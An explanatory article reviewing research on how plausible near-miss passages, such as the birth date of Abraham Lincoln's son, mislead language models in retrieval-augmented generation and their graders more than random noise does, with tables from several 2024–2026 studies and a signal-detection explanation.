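# Why plausible near-miss evidence misleads models and human overseers more than noise

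## What near-miss evidence is and how it differs from noise

Near-miss evidence resembles the evidence needed to answer a question, and may suggest an answer, but does not support the correct one. The idea matters mostly in work on language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece), which increasingly answer questions from documents retrieved by a search, and in work on the people and programs that check those answers. To illustrate the terms, suppose a person or model has to answer the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" and can see four passages.

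| Passage | Bearing on the question | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky on 12 February 1809. | Contains the correct answer | Gold passage |
| Robert Todd Lincoln, his eldest son, was born on 1 August 1843. | Right surname and right kind of fact, wrong person | Near-miss |
| Lincoln practised law in Springfield, Illinois, before he became president. | Right person, no date | Merely topical passage |
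| Sourdough rises because wild yeast gives off carbon dioxide. | None | Noise |

Every passage except the gold one is a distractor. Unlike the other distractors, the passage about Robert contains a date that a reader could mistake for the answer. Someone skimming for "Lincoln", "born" and a date will find all three there. The Springfield passage has no date to copy, but it takes up space and may give the impression that the sources cover the subject.

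Researchers define near-misses differently, usually under the name "hard distractors" or "hard negatives". *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) used Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had returned for the question, after a language model had removed any that contained the answer. This set probably includes many passages that are merely on the same topic. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used whole documents that share the source's topic and vocabulary. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used model-written distractors that echo a problem's surface details and typical mistakes while leaving its correct answer unchanged. The Lincoln question and the passage about Robert come from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often a model answers from an irrelevant passage when it should abstain. The Robert passage was classed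 as "related topic", which proved the least distracting of the study's four model-written types, so the running example is fairly mild.

It is also entirely true, and a careful reader can see that it concerns the son. Forged evidence is harder to handle because nothing inside the passage reveals the change. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited gold passages to support a wrong answer, the equivalent of changing 1809 to 1811. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one. A forged date for Abraham Lincoln meets that definition, but Robert's date does not, just as (in their own example) the birthplace of Bob's mother does not settle where Bob was born. Both kinds of passage are near-misses, but careful reading protects against only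 the unaltered kind.

### How evidence reaches a model and its overseer

A language model works from its context, which is the instructions, the question and any documents joined into one text. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step, as Gao and colleagues explain, the model scores every earlier token against its current position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from each token according to its weight. Nothing in this calculation labels a token as evidence or clutter, so the 1809 passage and the 1843 passage both get some weight. Research agents, which search repeatedly and keep what they find, routinely accumulate more than 100,000 tokens before they answer.

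The model also retains facts from its training, so it may need no documents to answer a question as easy as Lincoln's birthday. This complicates experiments, because a correct answer does not prove that the model used the gold passage. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context lacked the information needed to answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search fills the context before the model answers. An embedding model first converts every passage in a collection into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It also converts the question into a vector, and the search returns the k passages whose vectors are closest to it. A second, slower model called a reranker then processes the question together with each returned passage and reorders the passages by apparent relevance.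 The top few go into the context. Amiraz and colleagues built a typical RAG pipeline on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with vectors of 768 numbers and a reranker that reordered the top 20 results.

*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing k. A larger k misses fewer relevant passages but brings in more distractors. Both stages go by how well a passage seems to fit the question, without looking up Lincoln's birthday, and the passage about Robert fits rather well.

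An overseer is a person or model that must decide whether another system's output is right. A language model in this role is called a grader. Luo and colleagues used a small OpenAI model as their grader. It receives the question, a reference answer written by a person and the answer under test, and it returns a verdict of correct or incorrect, a score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence reason. With the reference answer, the grader can reject "1 August 1843" at once. Outside benchmarks there is often no reference answer, so the overseer has to check the evidence, frequently the same evidence that the system used. There, the wrong date comes with a genuine source about a Lincoln and a birth, so the overseer faces much the same selection problem as the model.

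### A model with two candidates

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, gives a simple explanation of why resemblance should matter. Gross (2006), in *When Seeing Is Misleading*, illustrates it with someone who rushes up to a stranger on a busy street corner, expecting a friend. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list information retrieval and jury decisions among the theory's applications. In the version relevant to near-misses, an evaluator scores each candidate on how well it seems to fit, with some random scatter in the scores, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

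Take two candidates, the gold passage and one distractor. Let d′ ("d-prime") be the gap between their average scores, in units of the standard deviation of the scatter. Subtract the distractor's score from the gold passage's score. The difference averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2, because both scores contribute scatter. The evaluator errs whenever the difference falls below zero, so

error rate = Φ(−d′/√2),

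where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Stanislaw and Todorov give the same relation as a proportion of correct choices, Φ(d′/√2). If an unrelated distractor sits 3 standard deviations below the gold passage, it wins about 1.7% of the time. A near-miss at d′ = 0.5 wins about 36% of the time, roughly twenty times as often. At d′ = 0 the choice is a coin toss.

These d′ values are illustrative, not measured. The formula converts a gap in scores into an error rate, but experiments have to establish that near-misses have small gaps.

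Even in this model, a near-miss causes more errors than any single piece of noise, but enough noise can cause just as many. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* (Das and Geisler, 2021) extends the calculation to many candidates, where the evaluator is right only if the gold passage outscores every distractor. Ten unrelated candidates at d′ = 3 produce an error about 10% of the time, and about 135 of them produce errors as often as the single near-miss at d′ = 0.5. A context of 100,000 tokens can hold several times that many short passages.

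The assumptions are fairly strong:

- The scores follow bell curves of equal width. Das and Geisler show that when the widths differ, picking the higher score is no longer even the best rule.
- The scatter in one score is independent of the scatter in the other. This is doubtful for passages that share most of their words. If whatever raises Robert's score also raises his father's, the common part cancels out of the difference, and errors become rarer than the formula implies.
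- The evaluator has no prior preference between the candidates and must choose one of them. A language model can abstain, rely on its training or blend several passages, and a human overseer can go and look for more evidence.

The model is best taken as a statement of why the effect is plausible. It does not predict accuracy in any real system.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Near-misses mislead more than noise" can mean several things, and evidence for one reading does little to support the others.

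**One near-miss does more harm than one unrelated item of equal length.** The two-candidate model addresses this reading. The lengths have to match because a longer context can lower accuracy whatever it contains. Luo and colleagues ran such a comparison with the source document always present. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower with look-alike documents than with random ones of similar length, while models from Google and xAI showed no consistent gap. Amiraz and colleagues report larger losses. Adding a highly distracting passage to the gold one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points compared with the gold passage alone, and by about 5 to 8 points compared with the gold passage plus a weakly distracting one. But neither of these comparisons used noise of matched length, and they tested older open models. This limited evidence seems to support the direction of the claim,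 but the size of the effect seems to depend a lot on the model and on how the researchers chose the distractors.

**Near-misses get past filters that stop noise.** They would therefore reach the model more often even if each one did no more harm there than noise does. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test in which models assessed candidate documents before answering. When the distractors were passages belonging to other questions, assessment raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three quarters. Passages written to assert a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate out, though assessment still improved the answers. Reranking has a similar weakness. Amiraz and colleagues found that it made the irrelevant passages near the top of the list more distracting on average,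 presumably because an irrelevant passage has to look relevant to be ranked highly.

**Errors from near-misses do not average out across judges.** This claim does not follow from the two-candidate model. If each judge's scatter were independent, pooling many judges would shrink it, and the gold passage would eventually win even at d′ = 0.5. The error persists only if the same passage misleads most of the judges. There is some evidence of this. Amiraz and colleagues scored the same passages with seven models from three families and found strong correlations between the models in which passages distracted them. However, those models were answering questions, and their correlation does not establish how a panel of overseers would vote.

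### With and without the gold passage

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the context contains the gold passage. The near-miss then has to outscore it, and a model that attends to the right passage can still answer correctly. Without the gold passage, every candidate is wrong, so an evaluator that must pick from the context will always err, whatever the value of d′. A good outcome then requires the model to abstain or answer from memory, and whether it does so depends on how strong the fit must be before it answers at all.

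Amiraz and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B five passages per question on Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries. It answered 56.7% correctly when a relevant passage was among the five and 12.8% when none was. Much of that gap reflects the missing answer, and some of it may come from harder questions, since a search is more likely to fail on those. The researchers still expect distracting passages to do more damage when no passage is relevant and the correct answer can come only from the model's memory.

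Models do not reliably abstain in that situation. Joren and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it; for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is expected, because retrieval made more questions answerable. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the context was insufficient. Setiawan tested three small models on missing and misleading evidence separately. They abstained reliably when the evidence was missing, but when a gold passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the questions despite explicit instructions about abstaining, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

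Related passages can also have the opposite effect and make a model decline to answer. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can host themselves, tested a simple version that put five retrieved abstracts in the context. When the relevant document was not among the five, two of Alibaba's Qwen models tended to treat the abstracts as the only information available and decline to answer. Their overall abstention rates were 74.9% and 49.8%, compared with 22.6% and 4.0% without documents, and some of the answers they withheld would have been correct. Whether a refusal counts as the same harm as a wrong answer depends on the scoring. The grader that Luo and colleagues used marks every refusal as incorrect, so its accuracy figures cannot distinguish a model that repeats Robert Lincoln's birthday from one that says it cannot tell.

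## Which passages mislead a model

Whether a passage misleads a model depends on the question, the model and whatever else is in the context. To exclude the effect of other context, Amiraz and colleagues gave the model one irrelevant passage at a time. They define a passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining.

### Measuring the distracting effect

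The procedure has four steps:

1. Discard the passage if it contains the correct answer, or if a separate model judges that the answer follows from it.
2. Put the question and the passage into a prompt with no other documents. The prompt instructs the model to answer from the documents, not to use its own knowledge, and to output NO-RESPONSE if no document contains the answer.
3. Write NO-RESPONSE into the answer slot in advance and run the model once over the whole text. The run gives a probability for every possible token at each position, including the probability of the first token of NO-RESPONSE.
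4. Subtract that probability from one.

In symbols,

DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage).

The passage lacks the answer, so the model should abstain. If the model gives NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.7, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.3. A value near 1 means the model will almost certainly answer.

The researchers considered two other tests, both of which measure something closer to real harm than the distracting effect does. One compares a model's answers with and without the passage, so the result depends on what the model remembers. The other checks whether the passage changes the answer when a relevant passage is also present, so the result depends on which relevant passage is used. The distracting effect does not depend on the relevant passage, and measuring it takes little compute because the model processes the prompt once and generates no text.

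The score is less reliable when a model answers from memory. Suppose a model sees the question about Abraham Lincoln's birthday and the passage about Robert, ignores the instruction, and replies "12 February 1809" from its training. The passage gets a high score even though it didn't mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues respond that answering from memory would raise the scores of all passages for a question by a similar amount, so they treat the score as a ranking of passages for the same question. That seems reasonable for comparing types of passage, but it is a weaker defence of their fixed cut-offs, which class a passage as "weak" if it scores below 0.2 and "hard" if it scores above 0.8.

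The score also treats every response other than NO-RESPONSE alike, so a model that would have written "the document does not say" counts as distracted. One of the seven models, the small Falcon-3-3B, often ignored the instruction to abstain, so its scores bunched near the maximum and reveal little about the passages. For the other models, the score is usually near one end of the scale. About 72% of the scores for Llama-3.1-8B were either weak or hard, as were about 90% for the two Qwen models.

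### Six ways to find a distractor

Amiraz and colleagues took some of their passages from Wikipedia and had a language model write the rest. Their simplest method was to run an ordinary search and keep the highest-ranked passage that did not contain the answer.

They also altered the search to look for passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. With E for the vector that the embedding model assigns to a text, this search uses

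E(question) − λ·E(answer)

in place of the question's own vector. The constant λ sets how hard the search pushes away from the answer. At λ = 0.5 it returned almost the same passages as the ordinary search, and at λ = 2 the results drifted off the topic and had a mean distracting effect of only 0.08. The researchers settled on λ = 1.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four more types of passage, guided by a few worked examples of each. One example concerns the city where the Petronas Twin Towers stand, Kuala Lumpur.

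| Type | What the passage should do | Worked example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discuss the question, then move to a similar entity, using only true statements | Visitors can buy tickets from an agency with its main offices in Rome |
| Hypothetical | Describe an imagined or past situation in which the answer would differ | Planners considered Petaling Jaya as a site for the towers |
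| Negated | Give a wrong answer and mark it as wrong | Petaling Jaya is not home to the towers but has other attractions |
| Hedged ("modal") | Give a wrong answer as a conjecture | A singer is not entirely sure, but remembers the towers as being in Petaling Jaya |

Of the written passages, hedged ones misled the models most on average and related-topic ones least. Ordinary search was among the most distracting sources on all four question sets, but search that avoids the answer was poor at finding distracting passages. No source was the most distracting throughout. Search with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage most often, but another method supplied a more distracting one for about 48% of questions.

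This order is a little surprising, since a hedged passage contains its own warning and a related-topic passage usually does not. The worked examples suggest a reason. The hedged passage links the wrong city, Petaling Jaya, to the towers in the question, while the related-topic passage links Rome to a travel agency. A model that looks for a city near the words "Petronas Towers" could be fooled by either passage, but a model that reads the sentence has a reason to consider only Petaling Jaya.

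### The "On the Road Again" example

In one example, Amiraz and colleagues compared two passages for the question of which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, because Willie Nelson wrote the song for that film.

The hedged passage mentions that many people believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for the three models with about 3 billion parameters, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the three with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The related-topic passage, which lists other Nelson songs and the films that used them, scored 0.03 or less for every model except Falcon-3-3B, for which it scored 0.34.

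Falcon-3-3B incorrectly answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when the hedged passage followed the gold passage, but it answered correctly when the related-topic passage followed instead.

The label "hedged" understates how clearly this passage denies the wrong answer. It describes the belief as "not actually correct" and later as a popular misconception. That was enough information to reject the film, but the small models still tended to answer. The 70-billion-parameter model almost always abstained, presumably because it made better use of the denial. The related-topic passage mentions the films *The Soldier* and *Brokeback Mountain*, but it ties each to a different song, which was enough to keep nearly all the models from using them.

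Another example shows that a passage's label can hide what misled a model. The question concerns the origin of the rhyme "roses are red, violets are blue", which the reference answer credits to Edmund Spenser. A passage of the negated type says that Shakespeare, Byron and Chaucer did not write it, but also says that such verses began in medieval French poetry, particularly with Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B was also given the gold passage, but it answered with Ronsard, the only poet the negated passage named without ruling him out.

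Among the paper's examples, a passage from ordinary search had the highest distracting effect, scoring 1.00 for all seven models. The question was when the Japanese series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the correct answer was April 2005. The passage was about a later dubbed version that began there on 29 September 2007. It concerns the right series, channel and kind of event, and does not mention an earlier broadcast.

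### Adding the gold passage

A score measured on a passage alone might not hold when the context also contains the answer. To check, Amiraz and colleagues paired the gold passage with either a weak or a hard distractor on Natural Questions and averaged the results over both orders.

| Model | Gold only | Gold and weak distractor | Gold and hard distractor | Loss from the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
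| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly, from the smallest models to the largest. The last column gives the difference from gold only, in percentage points.*

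The hard distractor hurt every model's performance more than the weak one did. This is good evidence that the score measures more than a reluctance to write NO-RESPONSE, because these passages also hurt performance when a correct answer was available.

The rows are less useful for comparing models, because each model's own scores determine which passages count as hard for it. Llama-3.3-70B was tested on passages that mislead it, and the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage would not have been among them. The largest model's loss of 5.9 points therefore probably understates how much better it resists any given passage than a small model does.

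The scoring may also understate the harm. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so a response that named both films would have passed.

### Which kind of nearness does the harm

Passages from a search tend to share the question's topic, its names and the form of its answer all at once, which makes it hard to tell which resemblance matters. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) varied these features separately while keeping the context length nearly constant.

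Each test had 300 short records, about 20,000 to 21,000 tokens in total, and one of them contained the answer. The questions were about characters from well-known fantasy novels, for example "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" (Dragonstone). The model had to return the answer and the number of the record that supported it. Only the other 299 records changed between conditions.

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
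|---|---|---|
| Notes about unrelated objects | 1.000 (51) | 1.000 (60) |
| Same fictional world, different kind of fact | 1.000 (36) | 1.000 (60) |
| Same sentence format, clearly different characters | 0.889 (36) | 0.967 (60) |
| Same sentence format, characters who share the surname | 1.000 (32) | 0.983 (60) |

*Share of correct answers, with the number of valid responses in brackets.*

Sharing a topic did no harm. Both models made their most errors when every record had the form "X's castle is Y" and the characters were otherwise unalike. When characters shared a surname, Claude Sonnet 4 returned to a perfect score, even though a model that matched on "Baratheon" could pick Robert's castle or Renly's. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name still separates the right record from the others, but they did not test this, and first names separate the records just as well in the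 condition that produced the most errors.

A score of 0.889 from 36 responses means only four wrong answers, and GPT-4.1's two lower scores reflect two errors and one error, respectively. The study's only statistically significant comparison was Claude Sonnet 4's drop of 11.1 percentage points between unrelated notes and same-format records (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2). The researchers did not directly test same-format records against shared surnames. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12 for four errors in 36 against none in 32, so chance could easily account for the difference.

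Missing data also make the result less certain. Of the 240 calls to Claude Sonnet 4, 35% failed, mostly because of rate limits and timeouts, and the calls that succeeded may have been the easier ones. A third model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, showed the same pattern, but 96% of its calls failed.

The study gives fair evidence that a shared topic is harmless when the records contain no rival answer, and some evidence that a shared format can be harmful even then. The study is too small to show that similar names are safer than different ones.

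### Testing a simple hypothesis

These results suggest the hypothesis that a passage misleads a model when it offers an answer of the right type and no cue that rules it out. If so, the passage about Lincoln's legal practice in Springfield should be fairly harmless, because it contains no date. The passage about Robert should do limited harm, because it gives a date but has the wrong first name. A forged passage that gives 1811 for Abraham should do the most harm.

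*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that comes close to a direct test. It has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for insufficient information. One asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. One passage correctly gives $5.15 for 1998, while another falsely gives $5.15 for 1997. Both suggest the same wrong answer, but only the true passage contains a date that rules it out.

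The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer correctly without a passage. A true passage about another year, place or entity led them to the wrong candidate in 29.3% of cases, and a false passage did so in 75.4%. When the gold passage was also present, the figures fell to 0.9% and 21.0%.

Removing the cue made a large difference. One passage is also true and the other false, so the study cannot separate the effect of truth from that of scope. But the difference in truth probably does not explain the result, because the false passage contradicts something the model had just answered correctly, which should make it easier to reject.

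In a small experiment in their paper's appendix, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a secret code among other sentences and asked a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to find it. When the decoy sentences had a code in the same format but a different label, such as "backup code", the model was right every time, so a single distinguishing word was enough to prevent errors. In the extreme case, the decoys were identical to the real sentence except for the number, and accuracy fell to 67% with one decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five, with 15 trials each. Nothing marked the right code in these trials, so a blind pick among the real code and k decoys would succeed 1/(k + 1) of the time, which is 50%, 33% and 17%. The model therefore did about as well as any reader could.

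The results for negation are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) changed one document in a set that supported the correct answer and measured how often an ordinary language model still answered correctly. Some altered documents denied the correct answer, for instance by stating that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world. With these documents, accuracy rose on all five question sets, by 14 to 24 percentage points, when it should have fallen if the denials had misled the model. On the largest set, with 327 questions, it rose from 32.4% to 54.7%.

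Won and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on matching words and on memory. The altered document repeats the correct name in a sentence much like the question, and the model seems to use the name and ignore the "not". In the passages Amiraz and colleagues used, the denied answer was wrong, so the same habit did harm. Whether negation hurts or helps therefore depends largely on whether the denied name is the correct answer.

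The results for the other altered documents fit the hypothesis better. Replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points. Shifting both the answer and its context to a different subject lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points, a smaller drop than replacement caused on four of the five sets. The fifth set had only 30 questions.

So a cue can be present without having any effect. Wang and colleagues checked for this by asking their models separately whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognised only 62.4% of the true but inapplicable passages as inapplicable, even though every passage stated its year, place or entity. They still chose the wrong candidate on 20.3% of the questions where they had recognised the mismatch, compared with 66.1% where they had judged the passage applicable. The 20.3% average includes one outlier, OLMo-2-13B,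 which chose the wrong candidate on 62% of the questions where it had recognised the mismatch. The other models did so on 7 to 19%. Because judging and answering were separate requests, a model may have noticed the mismatch in one and missed it in the other.

The kind of cue also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues' models did worst when a passage described a different entity with the same name. For example, a model asked for the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, might see a passage about the Adams Township in Coshocton County. Such passages misled the models 73.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% for one set of questions about the wrong location. This appears to conflict with Ghaffari and colleagues' result for shared surnames, but their test always included the gold record. When Wang and colleagues added the gold passage, the same-name figure dropped to 4.9%, still the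 highest of any group but not far from the one error in 60 that GPT-4.1 made. The question groups also came from different sources, so wording and difficulty may explain part of the gap between them.

The hypothesis still doesn't easily explain the four errors that Claude Sonnet 4 made on same-format records. Each of those 299 records named a different character, which should be a clear cue under the hypothesis. The number of records may explain the errors, since in the two-candidate model many weak rivals can cause as many errors as one strong one. But the records with shared surnames were just as numerous and had weaker cues, so they should have caused at least as many errors, and they caused none. Either that perfect score was luck, which is possible with such a small sample, or the format has some effect that the hypothesis leaves out.

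The first half of the hypothesis holds up well, because nearly all the passages that did clear damage offered a specific wrong answer of the right type. The second half should describe passages whose cues the model does not use, rather than passages that lack a cue. That version fits the cases where small models ignored denials, but it risks being circular, since any error could be explained afterwards by supposing that the model missed a cue. To test it, researchers would have to rank cues in advance, such as a different name, a different year, a hedge and a denial, and attach each of them to the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues did this for the difference between a mismatched scope and none. Amiraz and colleagues' written types vary the cue and the wrong answer together, so the greater effect of hedged passages compared with negated ones may be due as much to the answers Claude happened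 to invent as to the wording around them.

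## Near-misses and random text compared in controlled tests

A direct comparison of near-misses with noise requires two contexts that have the same question, gold passage and length, and differ only in the kind of distractor. In an early test of this kind, noise unexpectedly raised accuracy in some cases. For *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words and took 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. They gave each model the gold passage plus either random passages or related ones (the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer).

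One question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The gold passage describes how Solo won it from Lando Calrissian at cards. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrongly answered "Han Solo" when given only the gold passage, and again when the researchers added two passages about Solo and the ship. When the two added passages were instead about a novelist and the Android operating system, it answered "Lando Calrissian".

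| Model | Gold only | 1 related | 1 random | 8 related | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 56.4 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| Phi-2 | 44.4 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
| Falcon | 43.3 | 36.0 | 40.9 | 24.2 | 37.0 |
| MPT | 21.5 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 19.4 | 29.1 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly with the gold passage last, next to the question.*

Accuracy was higher with random passages than with related ones in all 71 matched comparisons in the results of Cuconasu and colleagues. The two conditions in each comparison had the same model, number of passages and position for the gold passage. The comparisons share questions and models, so they are far from 71 independent tests.

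The evidence that noise helps is less consistent. MPT gained almost 8 percentage points from eight random passages. Llama 2 lost about 8 points with the first random passage, recovered as more were added, and peaked at 58.6% with fourteen, only 2 points above its score with the gold passage alone. Falcon never gained in this test. Order also mattered. Llama 2 scored 34.7% when the gold passage came first and 18 random passages separated it from the question.

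The paper's reported gain of up to 35% is relative. With four search results in the context, whether or not they contained the answer, adding 15 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also raised accuracy, so the gain may have had little to do with the content of the added text.

### Why noise seemed to help

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiments and got almost the same numbers. With the gold passage nearest the question, Llama 2 fell from 56.5% to 42.8% with one related passage and to 48.8% with one random passage. With 18 passages, it scored 37.9% when they were related and 56.2% when they were random.

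Mazuryk and colleagues then changed the original experiment's prompt and settings one after another. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens and to reply NO-RES if no document held the answer. The software cut off every answer after 15 tokens and fed in the prompt as raw text, without the formatting that chat models are trained with around a user's message.

| Settings (each row keeps the changes above it) | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random |
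|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat formatting | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| 100-token limit | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| No NO-RES option, no five-token request | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly. These runs used the models without the heavy compression of the original study.*

Llama 3's accuracy was 53 points higher with fourteen random passages in the first row and 32 points lower in the second, but both differences are weak evidence about the effect of noise. In the first row, with the gold passage alone, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs contained placeholder text, such as a blank to fill in followed by a note to extract at most five tokens, and nearly all of those outputs were wrong.

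Chat formatting fixed this but made the models wordier, so some answers were cut off. For a question about the origin of the surname Mora, one output began with a statement that the answer could be found in a certain document, started to cite the document's title, and reached the length limit before getting to "Spanish". For Llama 3, cut-off answers rose from about 15% of all outputs with the gold passage alone to about 48% with 14 random passages, enough to explain the whole fall in the second row.

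Truncation doesn't explain Llama 2's apparent gain as well. In the second row, about half of its outputs were wrong and cut off, with or without noise. The NO-RES instruction is a more likely explanation. When Llama 2 was given only the gold passage, 51.7% of its wrong answers included NO-RES, even with room for 100 tokens and although the passage contained the answer. Removing both that option and the five-token request raised its gold-only score by 27 points but its score with noise by only 10, so noise appeared to help because the original prompt had lowered the gold-only baseline.

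An option to abstain can distort results in other ways. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions and found that offering "I don't know" as an option could increase the share of wrong answers chosen.

Under the last set of instructions, noise made little difference to any of the five models that Mazuryk and colleagues tested. Adding fourteen random passages lowered the scores of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Results varied more with a second prompt, which invited the model to reply that it was unsure. With that prompt, Qwen 2.5 gained 2.2 points from the noise and Llama 2 lost 5.0.

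The paper is less convincing on compression. It reports that noise still helps at full precision, but its figures show this only for MPT. In the same test, uncompressed Llama 2 dropped from 60.9% with the gold passage alone to between 41.0% and 53.6% with random passages. In the run shown in the table, which used different software, it stayed near 61%.

Mazuryk and colleagues used only random passages in their extended tests, so they did not rerun the related passages under the better prompts. Part of the 18-point gap between related and random passages could therefore also come from the old prompt, for example if related passages made Llama 2 more inclined to write NO-RES.

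It seems unlikely that the whole gap would vanish. Amiraz and colleagues tested two of the same models, Falcon-3-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that a single hard distractor lowered their scores by about 9 to 11 points. Here, fourteen random passages lowered them by 2.6 and 0.2 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts and Amiraz and colleagues picked their passages for being distracting.

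### NoisyBench: eleven datasets and seven models

*Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench, which compares the effects of near-misses and random text on reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer). Its 11 datasets cover questions to be answered from documents, difficult reasoning problems, tests of a model's values and biases, and customer-service tasks that require software tools. Each question appears in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with random chat histories between other users and a chatbot, and with near-misses.

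For the document datasets, the researchers used the near-misses already included. For reasoning and values, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long texts on each question's theme. A language model first checked that each text left the question intact, then that it neither contained nor implied the correct answer. The checks removed 2.7% of the examples and left 2,766.

These checks may have been fairly loose. Their prompts describe the text as an "incorrect option" and include questions such as whether it is a date when the answer is a date. That wording would suit a wrong quiz answer better than a document thousands of words long.

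| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

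*Average score over the 11 datasets (harmonic mean).*

Near-misses produced the lowest harmonic mean for all seven models, but this kind of average exaggerates some of the losses. It divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score near zero lowers it sharply. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 10.2 on one customer-service test without distractors and 0.8 with near-misses. Largely because of that test, its harmonic mean fell by 81%, while its ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

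Ordinary averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro are 80.2, 74.2, 67.3 and 57.0, in the order of the table. Every model still has its lowest average with near-misses, although for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that average is only slightly below the one for random chat (59.8 against 61.0).

Length is a possible confound, since most of the distractors ran to more than 12,000 tokens and the researchers did not equalise length across types. But random chats were the longest, so length can't explain why near-misses did more harm than chats. When the researchers tested mixtures of distractors at a constant total length, those with near-misses lowered scores more than the mixture of random documents and chats.

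Another worry is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many of the near-misses, helped judge the answers and was one of the models tested. But some of the largest losses occurred on document questions, where the near-misses came from the original datasets, so artificial writing cannot explain those losses. On Musique, which requires a model to combine facts from several passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without distractors, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with near-misses.

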